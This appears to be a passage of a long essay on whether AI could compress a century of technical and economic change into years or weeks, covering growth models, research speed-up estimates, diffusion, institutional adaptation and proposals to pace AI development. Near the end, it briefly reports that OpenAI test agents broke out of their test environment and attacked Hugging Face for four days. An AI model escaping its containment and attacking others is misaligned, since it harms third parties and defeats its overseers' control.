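New jobs may also arrive too late. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model firms that can automate existing work at once but need time to expand or to bring new products to market. In their model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts hired hours by 4.6 per cent immediately. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of a per cent at most, and hours recover after about seven years. If firms could expand instantly, total hours wouldn't fall even after the sudden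 gain. The model treats the whole population as a single household, so some people could suffer severe losses even when total hours fall only slightly. Both economists work at the AI company micro1.

Lehr and Restrepo's finding that slower progress lowers welfare is also less certain for a sudden change across most occupations. They note that rapid progress is most likely to help when workers move quickly and the technology improves slowly at first, and such a change would meet neither condition. Their calculations follow technologies that improved over 16 to 21 years. If AI brought the same change in five years, the five-year pause they recommend for routine jobs would last as long as the entire transition.

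The case against broad support would weaken too. Lehr and Restrepo reject it as wasteful because most recipients would have lost nothing. If most workers had lost income, a universal payment would mostly reach people who needed it, and officials wouldn't have to identify which workers had lost income to machines. But taxes on wages would raise less as the payments grew, so the government would have to tax capital or the firms that had gained.

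## Whether AI could compress an industrial revolution into years or weeks

A tax that rises over a decade comes too late for a transition that lasts five years. Whether a transition could go that fast depends on more than AI's abilities. AI would have to do research that only people do now, and the research would have to produce technology that works outside a computer. Someone would then have to manufacture it in quantity, and people and firms would have to change how they work. Any slow step would be a bottleneck, limiting the whole process however fast the others became.

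### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest argument for compression in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They claim that once AI could do the work of human researchers, technology would probably advance as much in under ten years as it did in the last hundred.

They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort grows much faster, because companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power each year for running models, and each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work:

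2.5 × 10 = 25-fold growth a year

The tenfold figure fits the fall in prices. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. More recently, prices have fallen more slowly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of the same work fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in November 2026. At that rate, roughly sixfold a year, the total would be about 16-fold instead of 25-fold. Prices also depend on competition, so neither figure measures efficiency exactly.

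More effort doesn't speed up research in proportion. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and discoveries get harder as people make the easy ones. Growth economists write this roughly as

speed of progress = constant × effort^λ / difficulty

where λ is at most 1 and difficulty rises with everything already discovered. Using an equation of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year.

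A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. At 4 per cent a year, research effort would grow about 50-fold over the next century. Fitting that century's progress into a decade when λ is 1 would take ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort would end the decade at about 500 times today's level. If λ is 0.5, it would have to reach about 5,000 times today's level.

| | Growth of research effort over ten years |
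|---|---|
| People, at 4% a year | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century of progress | 600-fold |
| Needed, with an allowance for slow experiments | 10,000-fold |
| AI after it matches human researchers, cautious case | 10 million-fold |
| AI after it matches human researchers, fast case | 100 trillion-fold |

The cautious case assumes that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give the cautious figure as ten billion in one passage, but the assumptions they list multiply to ten million.) The fast case includes a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's efficiency, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider about as likely as not.

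With margins this large, errors in the growth rates hardly matter compared with the starting point. Both cases begin when AI can do as much research as all human researchers together. Until AI can replace those researchers, running more copies of it may achieve little. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research output within two decades. Their evidence, from early 2025, came mostly from science questions and programming tasks with clear answers. They acknowledge that real researchers also have to choose what to study, coordinate with others and wait days for results.

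### Experiments that take as long as before

A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designers are. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of all research work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does a share s of the work instantly, progress speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore requires AI to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work. Fitting it into a year requires 99 per cent, and into five weeks 99.9 per cent.

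The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the slow steps weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to past automation in the United States, so it would underestimate growth if AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. But their result shows how long a few slow tasks can hold back an economy in which machines do most of the others.

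MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow progress, so they raise their estimate of the effort needed more than tenfold. If the weak links are strict, adding effort doesn't correct for slow experiments. In the formula above, a larger *k* can't get past the limit set by *s*, so ten million times as much thinking would achieve little more than ten thousand times as much. The outcome depends on how far extra thinking can replace slow experiments.

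They think AI can largely do so. It could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments and do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the most useful experiments to run. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and run more trials at once. These methods would work well where researchers now waste many experiments, but they would help less where the process being studied is itself slow, such as the growth of a tree or the gradual failure of a hip implant.

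They also reply that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to amount to a century of progress. Mathematics seems to be moving very fast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. But a century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would not transform the physical economy as the industrial revolution did.

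### Robots that build robots

AI would need factories to change the physical economy that much. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove the need for human workers in factories too. Today, more machines need more people to run and repair them. If robots could do all the mining, building and repair needed to make and maintain more robots, their number could grow like a population.

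| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Output rises tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots, with roughly today's physical technology | The robots and factories double in about a year |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build with molecules or atoms | The machines double in days or weeks |

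A rough calculation suggests how demanding a one-year doubling is. In rich countries, the stock of buildings and equipment is worth about three times a year's output. Suppose that the economy needed no workers, people consumed nothing, and 5 per cent of the stock wore out each year. The stock would then grow by

1/3 − 0.05 ≈ 28 per cent a year

and double in a little under three years. To double in one year, it would have to produce about three times as much for its value. That isn't absurd, since many factories now stand idle at night and robots don't need houses, but it would require large improvements in production as well as capable robots.

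Robots are still far from capable enough. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expected better software to improve control, and mass production to lower costs as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

Mines and power stations also take years to build, but growth can still be fast if each round of building is much larger than the last. If a mine takes three years to open and the number of robots doubles every year, eight times as many robots will be available to start the next round of mines. But building those robots requires metal before the first round opens, so the boom could easily stall at the start. Permits could delay it further.

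Davidson later discussed weekly doubling and the limits from natural resources with MacAskill (Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*). Energy is one of those limits. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the sun delivers about 170,000 terawatts to the Earth, roughly 13 doublings above current use. If energy use doubled every week along with the machines, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about three months.

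Davidson and Hadshar base the third stage, nanotechnology, mainly on biology and on how costs fall with experience. Bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, but nobody has built tiny machines that can do this and also make the goods people want. The robot factories are more plausible because engineers already know how to do most of what such factories would have to do. But they would take years, and the nanotechnology that might take weeks would come only after further inventions.

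### The growth modes behind "weeks"

Growth measured in weeks also appears in an older argument that doesn't depend on any particular machine. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of roughly steady growth described them well.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output, years | Speed-up over the mode before |
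|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 | 144-fold |

If another mode followed with a similar speed-up, output would double in 6.3/144 years, or 16 days. With the larger speed-up, it would double in nine days. By Broadberry's figures, British output doubled a little over three times between 1700 and 1870. At 16 days per doubling, the same growth would take about seven weeks.

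The 6.3-year doubling time for industry comes from the fitted curve. Doubling that fast requires growth of almost 12 per cent a year, which world output has never sustained. In recent decades it has taken about twenty years to double. If we use twenty years instead, output doubled 45 times faster under industry than under farming, and another 45-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about five months. At that rate, British growth from 1700 to 1870 would take about a year and a half.

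The evidence is also very thin, because the extrapolation rests on only two speed-ups and the output of hunter-gatherers is largely guesswork based on population. Hanson himself said the pattern only weakly suggested a new mode of growth. The extrapolation doesn't explain what would make growth faster. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he offered one possibility, computer copies of human brains that could work much faster than people, but nobody knows how to make them.

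A short doubling time wouldn't necessarily mean a short transition from the old growth mode to the new one. British growth took more than a century to accelerate from its early eighteenth-century rate to its 1850s rate. So even if Hanson were right about the next mode, the world could take years to reach it.

Hanson does not expect current AI to bring that mode soon. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means general purpose technology), a 2025 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that AI would take decades to have a big economic impact, as steam, electricity and personal computers did, because firms would have to reorganise and invest in other things that make AI useful. He thinks AI will probably transform the economy eventually, and suggests watching for a noticeable effect on GDP growth or on the share of people in work.

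### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the later stages in which people and firms decide to adopt the products and reorganise around them. Progress in methods can be very fast while the later stages take decades.

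The later stages depend on experience, and a better model doesn't help people gain it much faster. A hospital needs to know how often a diagnostic system fails on its own patients, and a maker of self-driving cars has to find rare dangers on real roads. Mistakes can do serious harm, so organisations start with small trials and expand slowly. A model can also pass a medical or legal examination without being able to do the job, because examinations test the parts that are easiest to write down.

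Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to spread faster than steam or electricity did because it arrives over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson, who quotes him in a post on Overcoming Bias, replied that reaching users is easy compared with adding economic value, which many firms have found hard. McAfee's point supports a short adoption lag better than it supports rapid intensive use.

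AI might also do some of the reorganising itself. A very capable AI could design a firm around its own abilities, without the decades factory owners needed to learn how to use electric motors well. The new firm wouldn't have to convince an old one to change, though even in French cotton spinning, new firms took a generation to replace old ones. A new hospital run by AI would still need licences, insurance and patients willing to go there.

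The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some kinds of acceleration need very few adopters. An AI company can use its models for its own research the day they are ready, without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt them. If that research then produced AI that could run companies and factories, the slow diffusion before then would be a poor guide to what followed. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agreed in a late 2025 article written with the main contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The two groups expected AI to remain a normal technology until someone built strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that the world would not stay normal if that happened within the decade. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such AI is close.

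### How fast AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

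METR's main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of the company's earlier progress in one. Considering all its evidence, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

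METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from using AI, but called this number very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. People still direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants.

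Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a road map for going faster. That may be true, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR itself considers this less than ideal.

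The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores show a smaller acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for this, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other choices. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR's conclusion rested mainly on the removed evidence. The public figures make some acceleration likely but don't establish that the rate has doubled.

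The index also includes only work that is easy to grade, so it could exaggerate progress on messier tasks, but it can miss progress too. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much even while AI has been solving famous open problems.

Even a doubling would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they may have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

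speed-up of methods = √(speed-up of researchers' work)

so the researchers would have to work six to nine times as fast. Ajeya Cotra widens this to between four and nine because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. She then raises her estimate to about ten, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated a similar speed-up, saying they worked about 12 times as fast with it, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated a lower minimum from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but in all his models the speed-up from coding agents alone is more than twofold if the new code is as good as the old.

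If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, it supports both sides of the debate. AI has made researchers much faster, but progress has only doubled because experiments still need computing power and training runs still take time. AI research needs no patients, mines or building permits, so other sciences would probably gain less from the same help.

The speed-up could still grow, since better models would help build the next ones. Rodriguez describes two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks, if the acceleration keeps compounding. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within twelve months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Anthropic has a safety threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească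 singură* reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might soon reach this threshold, and was treating it as reached by 10 November.

### How fast people use AI

Some customers switch to new models within months. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The company's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, but even the slower rate would more than quadruple revenue in a year. No steam engine spread that fast. But revenue only shows what customers pay for AI, and they may take much longer to learn how to get value from it.

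In August 2025, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only about 20 per cent three years after IBM introduced its first one. But workers used generative AI in only 5.7 per cent of their working hours, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. Firms were slower than individuals to adopt AI, with about 18 per cent of businesses saying they used it in a US Census Bureau survey at the end of 2025.

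Bick and his co-authors estimated from workers' reports of time saved that generative AI could have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since late 2022. That would be nearly half a percentage point a year, slightly more than steam added to British growth at its peak. This is an upper estimate because people may spend the saved time on something other than work, and they often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. When METR (2026) surveyed people, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, but METR had reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

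Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but by the end of 2024 they found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Losses may be appearing among people who have not yet started a career. Using American payroll records up to mid-2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the difference. If AI explains the rest, employers have so far reduced their workforces mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

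## What would change in a compressed transformation

So far, AI has spread slowly enough for most people to keep their jobs and most institutions to keep their schedules. If it compressed a century of technical change into ten years or less, some of the ways people adapted to earlier changes would still work, but others would barely have time to begin.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this pace by moving it into the past. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925:

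compressed date = 1925 + (actual date − 1925) / 10

People then walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events speed up too, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and 30 colonies become independent within a year.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasted thirteen days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and he settled on a naval blockade only after several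 days. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The length of the Cuban Missile Crisis depended on how fast ships sailed, crews assembled missiles and governments exchanged messages, so faster invention alone would not have shortened it. Faster progress would mainly have brought such crises closer together, with more than one nuclear close call a year by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count. Each crisis would also have become shorter if the new weapons acted faster, as missiles do compared with bombers.

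### Why unequal speeds matter

If everything sped up tenfold, including thought, conversation, harvests and elections, nothing would change. Kennedy would have 31 hours, but he would think and talk ten times as fast and could hold the same meetings. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill wondered whether such a speed-up would even be a meaningful difference.

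The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people still think and learn at the same speed and institutions keep the same schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing from 1925 to 2025 at its actual pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. In that time, people have to do their jobs, follow the news, debate new laws and raise their children.

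This picture slows all human activity equally, which makes it somewhat too bleak. In a real emergency, people can drop less urgent work, and machines can take over some of the reading and calculation. What matters is the ratio of the two speeds:

change per decision, compared with today = speed-up of technology / speed-up of decisions

If technology moved ten times as fast and governments decided three times as fast, each decision would have to cover about 3.3 times as much change as it does now.

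### Six ways of adapting, at three speeds

The table roughly estimates how much each means of adaptation could do before a century's worth of change was over. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of workers leave the workforce and 5 per cent of buildings and equipment wear out each year, and that retraining takes two years. It also assumes that elections come every four years and that legislators revise a law every three years, as Parliament did with the Factory Acts between 1844 and 1853.

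| | Ten years | One year | Five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational turnover | 22% of workers replaced | 2.5% replaced | 0.25% replaced |
| Retraining | Five courses in a row | Half a course | A few weeks' instruction |
| Legislation by trial and error | About three revisions | At most one | Emergency measures only |
| Elections | Two or three | A 1 in 4 chance of one | A 1 in 40 chance of one |
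| Social norms | Large but incomplete change | Mostly temporary habits | Almost no lasting change |
| Replacement of equipment | 40% worn out | 5% worn out | 0.5% worn out |

Generational turnover let British agriculture shrink as a share of employment without shedding workers. Over ten years, turnover could still account for about a fifth of such a shift, but new workers would struggle to choose a career, because technology would advance by forty years' worth during four years of training.

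Retraining has the same problem. On the compressed calendar, someone who began a two-year course in radio repair in 1927 would start with the technology of 1945 and finish with that of 1965, when transistors were replacing the valves she had learned to test. AI tutors might shorten the course. If the change took weeks, people could move only into work they could learn almost at once.

For legislation, consider the 31 years between Britain's first Factory Act in 1802 and the Act that created paid inspectors in 1833. At tenfold technical speed, a lag of 31 years spans

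31 × 10 = 310 years' worth of change

If legislators took 31 years to respond, as Parliament did, while change ran ten times faster, it would be as if a government had noticed a problem in 1716, four years after Newcomen's first engine, and appointed inspectors in 2026. This assumes that the acceleration lasts all 31 years. If it stopped after ten, the inspectors would arrive 21 years after it ended. To respond after no more change than Parliament did, legislators would have to act within 3.1 years at tenfold speed, within 16 weeks if a century of change took one year, and within 11 days if it took five weeks. The royal commission of 1833 took two months just to investigate.

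Political resistance caused most of the British delay before 1833, and a frightened legislature can overcome resistance quickly. Trial and error is much harder to speed up, because nobody can correct a rule until people have lived under it long enough to find its faults.

Voters would go through forty years' worth of change between elections. If the transformation lasted only one year, most electorates would not vote until it was over. Protest can work faster, as in June 1987, when South Koreans won direct presidential elections within weeks. But protesters can more easily stop a policy or remove a ruler than design a tax system for an economy they have never seen.

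Norms can change a good deal in ten years. Over twenty years, most Koreans stopped believing that families should support elderly parents, but pensions had not grown enough to replace that support. People can change their behavior within weeks, as they did when they stayed at home in 2020, but they often go back to their old habits.

Slow replacement of equipment also protects workers because it delays the new technology, as it did when factories kept using line shafts and water wheels. Owners could scrap equipment early if the savings were large enough, leaving lenders and pension funds with the losses. But nobody could rebuild most houses, roads and power stations in five weeks, so change at that speed would consist mainly of knowledge, software and whatever existing factories could make.

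### Leads that others cannot close

Britain led the world in cotton, iron and steam, but other countries had decades to copy its machines, and some overtook it. In a compressed transformation, a lead of the same length would give a country a much larger advantage. Suppose two countries grow at the same steady rate and one is a year ahead. If they grow by 2 per cent a year, the leader's economy is 2 per cent larger than its rival's. If they double every year, it is twice as large, and if they double every month, it is 2¹², or 4,096, times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the gap widens further if growth keeps accelerating.

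The leader could use such a gap to make its position permanent. It might buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, build solar farms at sea or in space before anyone had agreed who owned those areas, or file huge numbers of patents. A government with an automated army and police would no longer depend on people who might refuse its orders. AI systems can also be copied exactly, so each generation could be as loyal as the last.

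Speed explains only part of this danger. A perfectly loyal robot army would entrench a dictator even if it took fifty years to build, though citizens and neighbouring countries would then have time to notice and resist. Countries that fall behind might also copy new technologies faster than they used to, since the delay before countries adopt them has been shrinking for two centuries. But copying a factory is easier than taking back a mine or an orbit that someone else already controls.

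### Decisions that people stop making

People would also have good reasons to hand decisions to machines. Suppose an office can check 100 permit applications a day, and companies using AI begin to send it 1,000. The staff can read one in ten and let software decide the rest, or they can read every application and add 900 to the backlog each day. MacAskill thinks people might quickly become managers who spot-check the work of AI.

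Competition adds to the pressure to automate decisions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted four days, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. A company that expects such attacks will want software that responds at once. A government that expects to have 20 minutes to decide in the next missile crisis may likewise authorise a computer in advance to respond.

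Delegating work to software can be an improvement, because software doesn't get tired and may make fewer mistakes than a rushed official. But when many offices use the same system, they repeat the same mistake until somebody finds it, and the people who could have found it may be out of practice.

### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 several institutions moved faster than almost anyone had expected, which counts against the pessimistic assumption that their speed is more or less fixed. On 20 March the British government announced that it would pay 80 per cent of the wages of employees whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Employers could claim from 20 April, and the scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. The United States Congress also passed a relief act in March that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sent most adults up to $1,200.

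Vaccines came even faster by past standards. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

Both achievements relied on earlier work. Researchers had studied messenger RNA, the molecule in these vaccines, for decades. In 2005 they found a way to keep it from causing severe inflammation. Work on a related coronavirus had shown them which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days. Governments also ordered doses and paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

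Testing and manufacturing took most of the eleven months. Pfizer's final trial had more than 40,000 volunteers, but the company still had to wait until enough of them, 170 in the end, had caught the disease. A better design tool would have saved a few days at most.

Wage support also went most smoothly where a government could extend an existing system. British employers had been reporting wages to the tax office every payday since 2013, so officials could check claims against those records. Germany had subsidised short-time work for about a century and only had to loosen the conditions. In the United States, Congress chose a flat $600 because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Many applicants still waited weeks, and government auditors later estimated that fraud in unemployment benefits had cost at least $100 billion.

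So institutions can act within weeks, which counts against the strongest version of the pessimistic view. But the pandemic was an easier problem in one important way, because most of the jobs were expected to come back and governments could pay people to wait. If AI had taken over the work, the same payments would have kept people attached to jobs that no longer existed. Several million people also died before vaccines were widely available, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

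### Rules written in advance

If preparation made the difference in 2020, governments could prepare for compression too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend contingency plans with clear triggers for reassessing them. These triggers would include AI that can complete weeks-long software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They think annual assessments would be too slow, and accept that events may overtake much of the preparation if artificial general intelligence arrives within one to four years.

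Some rules are also easier to agree on before anyone knows which country or company will lead, because each then has a reason to accept limits on the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest deciding now how to allocate resources in space, and spreading data centres across several democratic countries.

Plans can work less well than expected. In 2019 an international index of readiness for epidemics ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Rules written in advance also can't anticipate every evasion, as the staggered shifts in Victorian mills showed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to job losses after they appear. That is reasonable at today's pace, but at tenfold speed, ten years' worth of change would happen during a year spent collecting evidence. These are still recommendations, and most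 of the work of turning them into law remains.

### Income support that starts by itself

Automatic income support can begin without waiting for a new law. Unemployment insurance already works this way for people who qualify. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to everyone as soon as the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Congress had not adopted the idea when the pandemic began, so it had to pass a relief act.

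Such a trigger might miss the losses that AI causes. If employers mainly stop hiring beginners, the people affected won't have lost a job and often can't claim unemployment insurance, and the unemployment rate may rise too slowly to start the payments.

Paying for support also gets harder as more people need it. If a share *u* of workers lose their jobs, and the government replaces a share *r* of their former pay by taxing the wages of everyone else, then

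extra tax on remaining wages = r × u / (1 − u)

When *r* is 60 per cent, the tax is about 7 per cent if a tenth of workers lose their jobs, 15 per cent if a fifth do, and 60 per cent if half do. If the shock were more than moderate, the money would have to come from the profits of the firms that had gained. A government could legislate for that in advance, but those firms would be better able to resist once they were richer.

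### AI help for officials

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI could speed up some of these institutions' work by summarising evidence, drafting rules and looking for loopholes before a law takes effect. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, for example, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

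MacAskill expects companies to adopt such help well before governments do, because governments have stricter rules on privacy and purchasing, and voters may not accept handing political power to a machine. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could instead sit 24 hours a day, with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this might help a little but was unlikely to provide nearly enough time, and Congress would first have to agree to it.

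In many cases, AI would also speed up analysis when the main delay is political opposition. Better analysis might have shortened the factory inquiry of 1833, but campaigners for a ten-hour day would still have had to win over or defeat people who profited from long hours. Advice from AI systems could also be biased if officials relied on systems built by the companies they were regulating. Governments can reduce these problems by testing several systems on routine work before an emergency, while people still have time to check the answers.

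### An agreement to slow down

The most direct response to compression is to prevent some of it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Some signatories had doubts even about this. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

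Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He had two reasons, that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees.
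- Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he writes, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That may be true of technical safety research, but in the wider society two years is only enough time to replace about 5 per cent of the workforce and pass perhaps one new law. Governments would gain most by spending the time on preparations that take long to complete, such as payment systems.

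In November, Amodei proposed a law with more specific limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a ban on passing certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency would set the capability levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

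Anthropic has introduced a shorter wait of 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. A simple calculation shows how much difference the length makes. If each model depends on the last and all other progress stops during the wait, then

new pace / old pace = time between models / (time between models + wait)

| Time between models without a wait | Pace with a 14-day wait, % | Pace with a 75-day wait, % |
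|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93 | 71 |
| 60 days | 81 | 44 |
| 14 days | 50 | 16 |

A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little at first, but much more if development starts to accelerate sharply. With a 75-day wait, a company could complete at most about five rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's rule. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, and a company might make each new model a larger advance.

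Amodei's critics disagree about whether he asks for too much or too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to him setting the terms at all, because Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect that lead, and Amodei writes that coordination would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

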